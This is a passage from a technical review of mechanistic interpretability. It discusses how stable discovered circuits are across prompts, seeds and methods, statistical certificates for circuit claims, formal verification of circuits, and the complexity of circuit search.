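*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats this variation as a sampling problem. On their account, a circuit search aims to measure each edge's average effect over every prompt the task could contain. Researchers estimate these averages from a limited set of prompts, then keep the edges that score highest. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its average. With EAP,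 the faster approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

They then tested how much the final circuits varied. For bootstrap resampling, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They reran the search on each dataset for IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. The average was 0.790 when they generated new datasets instead, and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts.

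Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than individual edges are to sampling noise. The result is puzzling because bootstrap samples should vary about as much as new samples of the same size. The three tests may have differed in other ways, such as the number of prompts. The paraphrasing test also left out subject–verb agreement, so its average covers fewer tasks.

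They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. A fixed threshold is risky without a baseline. When Sheng and Fu repeated their search on the same logic-proof model, the ten highest-scoring groups of connections had an index of 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77.

Researchers can reduce this variation by averaging over more runs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method that repeats a search under 1,000 random deletions and combines the results. In a test on 100 classes of images, 40 independent runs of the whole procedure produced circuits with an average index of 0.973. Much of the instability in other methods may therefore be avoidable.

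Unstable edges may not matter if the circuit is only used to build something else. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to build steering vectors that reduce unwanted behaviour. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), two samples of examples gave circuits with an index of 0.579. But the resulting vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.969, and reduced the behaviour by similar amounts. The method averages over the features in a circuit, so the vector depends little on which edges connect them.

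Different inputs can also produce different circuits because the model processes them differently. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scores every edge by how much ablating it alone changes performance, instead of classifying it as inside or outside the circuit. Sun compares two of these "soft circuits" using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the edges have the same order of importance in both.

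Sun divided addition problems into 64 types by how many digits each number had, from one to eight, and found a soft circuit for each type in Gemma-2-2B. Grouping the types whose circuits had a correlation of at least 0.6 gave about five families. Problems with a longer first number belonged to a different family from problems with a longer second number, although swapping the numbers doesn't change the sum. For some pairs of types that differed only in the order of the two lengths, accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points.

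Sun concludes that the model has not fully learned that the order of the numbers is irrelevant. The number of families depends on the threshold (at 0.4 there is only one), but the difference in accuracy does not. Here the instability reveals a weakness in the model that a single addition circuit would hide.

Stability isn't always desirable either. When a logical expression contains only "not", adding parentheses never changes its value. But Sun found that the small language model phi-1.5 used different circuits for expressions with and without parentheses, and its performance fell by 40% when parentheses were present. When an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change its value, so a competent model should process the two versions differently. The circuits differed here too, but performance stayed about the same.

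### Training seeds and checkpoints

A mechanism can persist through training even when its components change. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* follows circuits in Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. Some heads that had a particular role in IOI or Greater-Than later played it more weakly or stopped, but the models still performed the tasks well. On IOI, the overall algorithm stayed the same while different heads carried it out. A claim that named specific heads might therefore have become false with further training, even though a description of the algorithm would have stayed accurate.

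Conversely, the same components can evidently recur from one example to the next before a model can do the task. Li and Subramani tracked the consistency of circuits across examples while OLMo-2-1B was training. Consistency peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined, although the model's accuracy was around chance for most of training.

There is less evidence about models that differ only in their random starting weights. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers that differed only in these weights. A cue at the start of each prompt told the model either to copy a token from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, copying depended on the attention heads after the first layer, and the memorised answers depended on the MLP blocks in those same layers. The seventh failed the test for this separation, so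 models with the same training and abilities may still be organised differently.

Sheng and Fu studied a larger change in training by comparing an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. After finding little overlap beyond chance between the two models' circuits, they checked the result by scoring individual weights and adding up the scores for each head, which left no ties at the cut-off for the top ten heads. The overlap was 0.00585, compared with 0.00534 for random selections.

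One functional claim about the sparse model's circuits held up better, namely that some components help combine rules. Some proofs required a combination of rules, and their circuits contained components absent from the single-rule circuits. Removing those components lowered accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or above. Another model may still combine rules with different components.

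### Changes of method

Changing how components are scored can change a circuit more than changing the task does. Besides EAP-IG, Li and Subramani used relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. For the same task and model, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an average index of 0.23, while circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

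Méloux and colleagues compared seven variants of EAP and its settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In one case, an IOI circuit of nine edges shared only one edge with the six-edge median of the seven circuits, a Jaccard index of 1/14 = 0.071. Both circuits gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of the prompts, so they should not be counted as two good rival explanations.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven analysis choices together: the search objective, the type of ablation, the source of corrupted inputs, the metric, the threshold, the prompt format and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would submit the same account of a model under the European Union's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems.

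The experiment covered 15,840 combinations of choices for IOI in GPT-2 small, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%. Mahale converted each circuit into a simple statement about where the behaviour is located and how many components it involves. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) was that the behaviour is in the early layers and widely distributed. The next most common (28.5%) was that it is in a few components in the late layers.

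Much of this disagreement was about size, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only the locations of circuits of the same size, the statements still differed 27% of the time. Random circuits of matching sizes disagreed 38% of the time, so the searches found something real, but not enough to establish where the behaviour is located.

### Interchangeable circuits and uncorrelated circuits

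Mahale's results seem to contradict those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, who found that circuits with different edges carried out the same computation. Each of their prompts contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, so that the model should predict the target next. The words came from one of four frequency bands in the training data, or from a control mixture of all four. They ran three searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

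Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index. The researchers tested whether this reflected different mechanisms by adding the edges found only in one band to the edges common to all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on words from that band and by 0.733 on words from other bands. The added edges therefore gave 97% as much benefit on words from other bands as on words from their own. Across the five models, this figure ranged from 81% to 97%.

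Swapping internal states between prompts from different bands also gave the predicted answer at least 94% of the time in the four larger models, almost exactly as often as swapping within a band. The tests could also detect a real difference, since in the six small models that used separate components to copy and to recall memorised answers, adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

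The copying circuits were not completely interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on less frequent words got 92.1% of prompts with more frequent words right, while circuits found on more frequent words got only 71.7% of prompts with less frequent words right. The researchers attribute this to size, since the circuits for less frequent words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for more frequent words.

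Mahale argues that the IOI circuits cannot be interchangeable in this way, because they succeed on different sentences. Two circuits agreed on whether a sentence was right or wrong 60.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa compares such agreement with what two unrelated circuits of the same accuracy would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Chance agreement was about 59.7%, so kappa was only 0.015.

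The studies' different results are more likely due to the kinds of circuits they admitted than to their different tasks and models. In the four larger Pythia models, every copying circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. A third of the IOI circuits had only 10 edges, and IOI circuits of the least accurate size got 51% right, about chance for a choice between two names. We would not expect circuits performing at chance to agree on particular sentences, so their disagreement is not evidence of different working mechanisms.

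Mahale's selection rule is probably why these circuits were accepted. More than half of the accepted circuits came from a single metric, comprehensiveness, which usually measures how much the output changes when part of the model is removed. Only 0.3% of analyses with this metric failed to produce an acceptable circuit, compared with 63% to 78% for the other three metrics. Removing a few important edges can damage a behaviour even if those edges cannot produce it alone.

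When right and wrong answers are compared, accurate circuits also agree often just because each is usually right. Mahale's most accurate group of circuits averaged 95% accuracy, and its circuits agreed with one another up to 92% of the time. Two circuits with 95% accuracy and unrelated errors would agree 90.5% of the time ($0.95^2+0.05^2$). Kappa is low despite this high agreement because it depends on whether the circuits make the same few errors.

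The same arithmetic weakens one piece of evidence for a shared computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the copying circuits in the four larger models agreed on which prompts they got right 78–93% of the time. Those circuits had average accuracies of 88–96%, so they would agree about 79–92% of the time even if their errors were unrelated. Kappa might be close to zero for them as well. The case for a shared computation therefore rests on the experiments that added edges and swapped internal states.

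Bayat Makou and colleagues also changed the inputs and kept the method fixed, while most of Mahale's choices concerned the method. In Mahale's study, the random seed determined the sample of prompts. Holding the seed fixed lowered the rate of conflicting statements by less than 0.1 percentage points, while holding the metric fixed lowered it by 13.8 points. The results are compatible because one method can find interchangeable circuits for different inputs, while different methods select circuits that meet different standards. A fairer test of Mahale's objection would keep only the IOI circuits that do the task well and check whether edges from one improve another.

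### Sampling noise and stable artefacts

Instability alone does not prove that a circuit is unidentifiable, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two edges have average effects of 1.00 and 0.98, each effect varies independently between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a search keeps only the edge with the higher score. The search would choose the wrong edge about 44% of the time with 25 prompts, but only about 0.2% of the time with 10,000. The edge with the larger average effect is identifiable in this example, and the instability comes from using too few prompts.

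By contrast, in the network where nodes $A$ and $B$ both copy the input, {A} and {B} remain equally faithful however many prompts we use. But a search that always tries removing $A$ first would return {B} every time, so its result would be perfectly stable across samples, with a Jaccard index of 1.

Repeating the search with more and more prompts can help explain an unstable result. If the circuits converge, the variation was probably sampling noise. If they settle into separate groups, the groups may be competing explanations of the same behaviour. Méloux and colleagues saw hints of such groups in GPT-2 small, but a few edges close to the threshold could also have caused them. Deciding between these possibilities would require testing whether a circuit from each group reproduces the model's behaviour.

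Some changes alter the question being tested. Méloux and colleagues also corrupted inputs with random noise, and the circuits they found changed with the amount of noise. Strong and weak noise are different interventions, so different edges could matter for each. The resulting circuits could both be correct, in which case a claim should state the amount of noise.

A stable result can also be an artefact of the method. In Sheng and Fu's comparison, most of the overlap between heads came from breaking ties in numerical order. In Mahale's study, all 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement about the model, but so did every random set of edges of the same size, because sets that large reach every component. Controls such as random circuits, circuits for an unrelated task or an untrained network can reveal when stability comes from the method.

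Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running a search at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in their experiments. Majority voting removes edges that appear by chance, but it keeps artefacts, because they recur in every run.

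## Certifying a claim with a limited number of interventions

Suppose someone claims that swapping a certain set of attention heads transfers the answer from one prompt to another more than 90% of the time, and the swap works on 91 of 100 prompts. This is weak evidence for the claim, because a true rate of exactly 90% would produce at least 91 successes about 45% of the time. A claim therefore needs a rule for deciding when the evidence is sufficient, even if it states a metric, range of prompts and threshold.

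### Tests on six published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied formal hypothesis tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers with compiled weights, and the other four were for IOI, Greater-Than, induction and completing variable names in Python documentation. A perfect circuit should pass three tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model outscore each other about equally often, with the circuit ahead on 40–60% of examples.
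- Independence: after the circuit's removal, the score of what remains is statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
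| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The IOI and Greater-Than circuits did better than random subgraphs containing 90% of the full model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

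The equivalence test is an odd measure of whether a circuit preserves behaviour, because it doesn't account for the size of the differences. A circuit would fail if its logit difference were always 0.01 below the model's, but would pass if its logit difference were 2 above the model's on half the sentences and 2 below on the rest.

A more general weakness is that a circuit passes each of these tests unless the data provide enough evidence against it, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure. A pass is therefore weak evidence for a circuit unless the test had a good chance of rejecting the circuit if it were wrong.

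Ordinary tests are also valid only if the researcher fixes the number of examples in advance. Someone who checks the result repeatedly and stops when it looks good will make errors more often than the test's stated rate. For the score of a single given circuit, Asiaee solves this with confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often the researcher checks. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to claims about which circuits exist, and derives the minimum number of interventions needed to establish them.

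### Information distance

A certificate of level $\alpha$, as defined by He and colleagues, is a rule under which the probability of asserting a false claim is at most $\alpha$, whatever the true mechanism and however long the experiment runs. The claim is treated as unproven until the data support it, unlike in the tests of Shi and colleagues.

A simple version works like a series of bets. Suppose we want to show that a success rate is above 0.90, and we suspect that it is 0.95. The evidence starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by $0.95/0.90 \approx 1.056$, and each failure multiplies it by $0.05/0.10 = 0.5$. If the true rate is 0.90, the average factor is

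$$0.90 \times 1.056 + 0.10 \times 0.5 = 1,$$

so the evidence has no tendency to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, even if we check after every intervention. We can therefore assert the claim at 20, with $\alpha = 0.05$.

If the true rate is 0.95, the logarithm of the evidence grows by an average of

$$0.95\,\log\frac{0.95}{0.90} + 0.05\,\log\frac{0.05}{0.10} \approx 0.0167$$

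per intervention. Reaching $\log 20 \approx 3.00$ takes about 180 interventions.

This growth rate is the information distance between the true success rate and the nearest rate that would make the claim false. In general, an experimenter can choose among several interventions. If $P_\theta^a$ is the distribution of outcomes that mechanism $\theta$ produces under intervention $a$, the distance is

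$$D^*(\theta) = \max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta'}\ \sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta^a \,\|\, P_{\theta'}^a\big)$$

where $\theta'$ ranges over all mechanisms that falsify the claim, and $w_a$ is the share of trials that use intervention $a$. The KL divergence measures how strongly an average outcome favours the true mechanism over the false one. The formula takes the false mechanism that is hardest to rule out, then chooses the mix of interventions that makes ruling it out as easy as possible.

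He et al. prove that any certificate guaranteed to eventually assert a true claim needs at least $\log(1/\alpha)/D^*$ interventions on average. For a threshold of 0.90 and $\alpha = 0.05$, the minimum averages are as follows.

| True success rate | Minimum average number of interventions |
| --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 42 |
| 0.95 | 180 |
| 0.92 | 1,260 |
| 0.91 | 5,200 |
| 0.905 | 21,000 |
| 0.90 | No number is enough |

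When the success rate is close to the threshold, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed. In the limit of very small $\alpha$, an experimenter can achieve the minimum number even without knowing anything about the mechanism in advance. At ordinary error levels, real certificates need several times more interventions than the minimum because they have to allow for many possible success rates.

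If the distance is zero, the probability of certifying the claim is at most $\alpha$ at every sample size, even when the claim is true. The distance is zero whenever a mechanism for which the claim is false produces the same data, so the claim is not structurally identifiable. In network S, for example, no amount of zeroing components and recording the output can certify that $B$ reads $A$, because network M would give the same results. A single path patch is enough to certify that $B$ reads $A$.

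He and colleagues give a similar example with two noisy networks. One is recurrent, with four units that feed back into one another, and the other is a chain that passes information only forwards. In both, the output two steps later matches the input 57.8% of the time. But the recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information, and the chain has 0. This measure, which comes from a theory of consciousness, is zero if some part of the network can be cut off without loss. Setting the input and reading that output can never distinguish the networks, but recording one internal unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

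### One witness or every smaller set

A statement about the size of a circuit combines two claims that take very different numbers of interventions to establish. One working set, called a witness, establishes the existential claim that some set of at most three heads suffices. Establishing the universal claim that no set of two heads suffices requires ruling out every pair.

For an existential claim, the number of interventions needed depends on the set with the highest success rate. Testing many sets makes a lucky result more likely, so He and colleagues correct for this by averaging the evidence over the candidates. With 470 candidates, the evidence for a single witness has to reach roughly $470 \times 20 = 9{,}400$ instead of 20. Because evidence grows exponentially with the number of interventions, this takes only about three times as many. In their language-model experiments, multiplying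 the evidence for all candidates together, which is also valid, took 5 to 143 times as many interventions as averaging.

Certifying a claim doesn't require a list of candidate sets in advance. A search can generate sets one at a time, with less weight on later ones, as long as each set is tested only on interventions made after it was generated. The number of interventions needed then depends on how early the search generates a working set, not on how many sets exist.

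For a universal claim, the interventions needed to rule out each smaller set add up. At a threshold of 0.90, ruling out a set that never works takes only 2 interventions, because a set with a 90% success rate would fail twice in a row only 1% of the time. A set that works half the time takes at least 6, and one that works 85% of the time takes about 245.

A universal claim needs no correction for the number of sets. If the claim is false, at least one smaller set reaches the threshold. Asserting the claim would require wrongly ruling out that set, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$ no matter how many other sets there are.

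### Similar accuracy, different circuit sizes

He and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random seed. In each test, they took an IOI sentence and a second version in which the other name was repeated. They performed an interchange intervention, replacing the outputs of a set of heads at the last token with those heads' outputs on the second version. The intervention succeeded if the model then preferred the second version's answer.

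The experiments covered every subset of the 14 most influential heads in each model, using 2,048 pairs of sentences, and every pair of heads among all 144.

| Model | Task accuracy | Success rate of best pair | Success rate of best three | Heads needed for 90% | Heads needed for 95% | Median interventions to certify the 90% claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 | 93,916 |
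| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 | 72,728 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 656 |

Accuracy therefore doesn't determine circuit size, even among models that differ only in their seed. But because circuit size depends on a success threshold, a modest difference in success rate can change it by a whole head. Seed 777's best pair of heads works 95.6% of the time and seed 49's works 90.7% of the time, so the two models have the same circuit size at a 90% threshold but not at 95%. During the second half of seed 21's training, its circuit size at the 95% threshold went from two to three and back to two, while accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. Reporting success rates along with circuit size would show how close each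 model is to the threshold.

### Predicting the cost in advance

The GPT-2 experiments used tables of known success rates. He and colleagues also tested seven instruction-tuned models, with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters, for which no such tables existed. The tasks were IOI, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions, and the tests covered 16 combinations of model and task.

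For each combination, the researchers used a search to find small candidate sets of heads and a pilot to estimate their success rates. They then recorded their claims, the candidate sets and the predicted number of interventions, before testing the claims on new prompts. The thresholds ranged from 50% to 98%.

Of the 223 existential claims tested, 220 were certified, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. Each certified set also exceeded its threshold on a separate validation sample. The number of interventions fell within the predicted 80% interval for 89% of the certified claims, so a researcher can estimate how many interventions a claim will need before testing it.

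The three failures were all at the 98% threshold in the smallest model. After 200,000 interventions each, the most-tested sets had success rates of 98.04% to 98.10%. If a true rate were 98.04%, certifying that it is above 98% would take at least 730,000 interventions on average. These claims may well be true, but 200,000 interventions were too few to establish them.

The same method certified claims about the internal mechanism behind refusals of harmful requests.

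Judging a claim from an estimate alone is much less reliable than certifying it. In the GPT-2 models, He and colleagues tested claims whose threshold was half a percentage point above the best set's true success rate. Estimates wrongly supported these claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. In 3,600 tests of false claims about these models, the certificates never supported one.

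All 118 universal claims also received certificates. Ruling out every head individually took 672 to 2,560 interventions per model. Ruling out every pair took 110,000 to 330,000, or about two per pair. Ruling out larger sets would quickly become impractical. The 576 heads of one 3-billion-parameter model form 31.7 million sets of three, which would take over 60 million interventions to rule out at two per set.

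This is why many of the certified sizes are ranges. For IOI in that model, the size at the 90% threshold is between three and six heads. The upper and lower limits were equal in six of the 16 combinations. Three Qwen2.5 models recalled capitals almost perfectly, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two heads and the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models needed exactly three.

### What a certified set leaves open

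This kind of certificate establishes joint influence under one intervention. The best set in GPT-2 small is three of the four S-Inhibition Heads, without the Name Mover Heads that copy the answer to the output. This doesn't contradict the 26-head IOI circuit, because the swap leaves every other component working. The three heads carry enough of the signal to change the answer, but other components still turn that signal into a name.

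The certificate also does not show how information passes between heads in the set. Two of the three heads are in layer 8, so they cannot pass information to each other. The same statistics require only a series of successes and failures, so they should also work for path patches once someone states a claim about a connection and defines success for it.

An existential claim also remains true if a hundred other sets work equally well. Certifying that a set is the only one of its size would require a universal claim about all the others. He and colleagues know that only one pair exceeds 90% in the five models with different seeds because they tested all 10,296 pairs. In GPT-2 small, they tested only the 364 sets of three that can be formed from the 14 selected heads, out of 487,344 possible sets.

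The 5% error limit applies to each certificate separately. Claiming that a circuit has exactly three heads requires three certificates, one for the working set, one against single heads and one against pairs, so the claim's probability of error could be as high as 15%. A stricter limit on each certificate would reduce this probability, and the number of interventions needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$.

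### Proofs over a whole input region

A circuit with a success rate above 90% can still fail on some prompts, and even a perfect record on sampled inputs doesn't rule out failures on other inputs. Instead of sampling, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a neural network verifier, a program that can prove that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a region.

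A neural network verifier can test a circuit by comparing the full network with a copy in which everything outside the circuit has a fixed value. Both receive the same input, and the verifier checks whether any input in a given region could make their outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. A search then removes components from the circuit one at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove that no such input exists.

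The regions were small neighbourhoods around images from four datasets. Hadad and colleagues compared the resulting circuits with those the same search found using sampled inputs.

| Dataset | Sample-based circuits that held throughout the region | Average size, sampled / proved | Average time, sampled / proved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 seconds / 50 minutes |
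| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 seconds / 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 seconds / 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 seconds / 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits held throughout their regions and were only slightly larger. Hadad and colleagues got similar results for replacement values. When they let the ablated components take any values that inputs in a region could produce, only 33–63% of circuits found with zero or mean ablation still matched the model.

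These guarantees are stronger than those of a statistical certificate, but they cover much less. Current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models, and a proof about the neighbourhood of one image does not apply to images outside it. He et al. can test models with billions of parameters because they accept some failures and a small probability of error.

More than one circuit may be provably correct on every possible input. Hadad and colleagues illustrate different kinds of minimality with a network that combines six nodes by XOR, so its output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Node $v_1$ copies the input $x_2$, while $v_2$ and $v_3$ copy $x_1$. Nodes $v_4$ and $v_5$ each compute $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, and $v_6$ is always 0. The network's output always equals $x_2$. The circuit $\{v_1\}$ reproduces this output exactly, and so does $\{v_2, v_4\}$, because the two copies of $x_1$ cancel.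 The two circuits share no nodes, and neither contains a smaller circuit that works.

The same network shows why removing components one at a time is a weak test of minimality. In the circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$, removing any single node changes the output, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids this problem if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, which they guarantee by imposing conditions on the inputs and replacement values. Ordinary tests may not have this property. When Shi and colleagues removed edges from the IOI circuit one after another, its faithfulness rose at some steps and fell at others.

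### Limits on finding the smallest circuit

Information distance determines how many interventions it takes to test a given set of heads, but not how hard it is to find a set worth testing. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study how much computation this search takes. One problem they analyze is to find a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the full network on a single input, or report that none exists.

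Many versions of this problem are NP-hard, even for shallow networks. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size. For many of these problems, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out efficient algorithms that guarantee a nearly optimal answer or succeed with high probability on every case. Requiring a circuit to work on all inputs, rather than a few known ones, can make the problem harder.

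These results rule out a fast, general method that always finds the smallest circuit, but it may still be possible to check a proposed circuit quickly or to find small circuits in particular networks. The theorems concern the worst case for multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as components, and trained transformers may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the failures of existing search methods suggest they are not. But He and colleagues' search found working sets of at most seven heads at the 90% threshold in all 16 combinations of model and task. The search was not guaranteed to find the smallest sets, which is a separate and harder problem.

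A weaker goal is achievable. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it works and contains at least one component whose removal would break it. To find one, we can put the components in order and remove them from one end. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one more component must break the behaviour. A binary search finds such a point in about 10 tests for a network of 1,000 components. But the resulting circuit can contain many components it doesn't need. In the XOR network, $\{v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5\}$ is quasi-minimal, although $v_1$ alone is sufficient.
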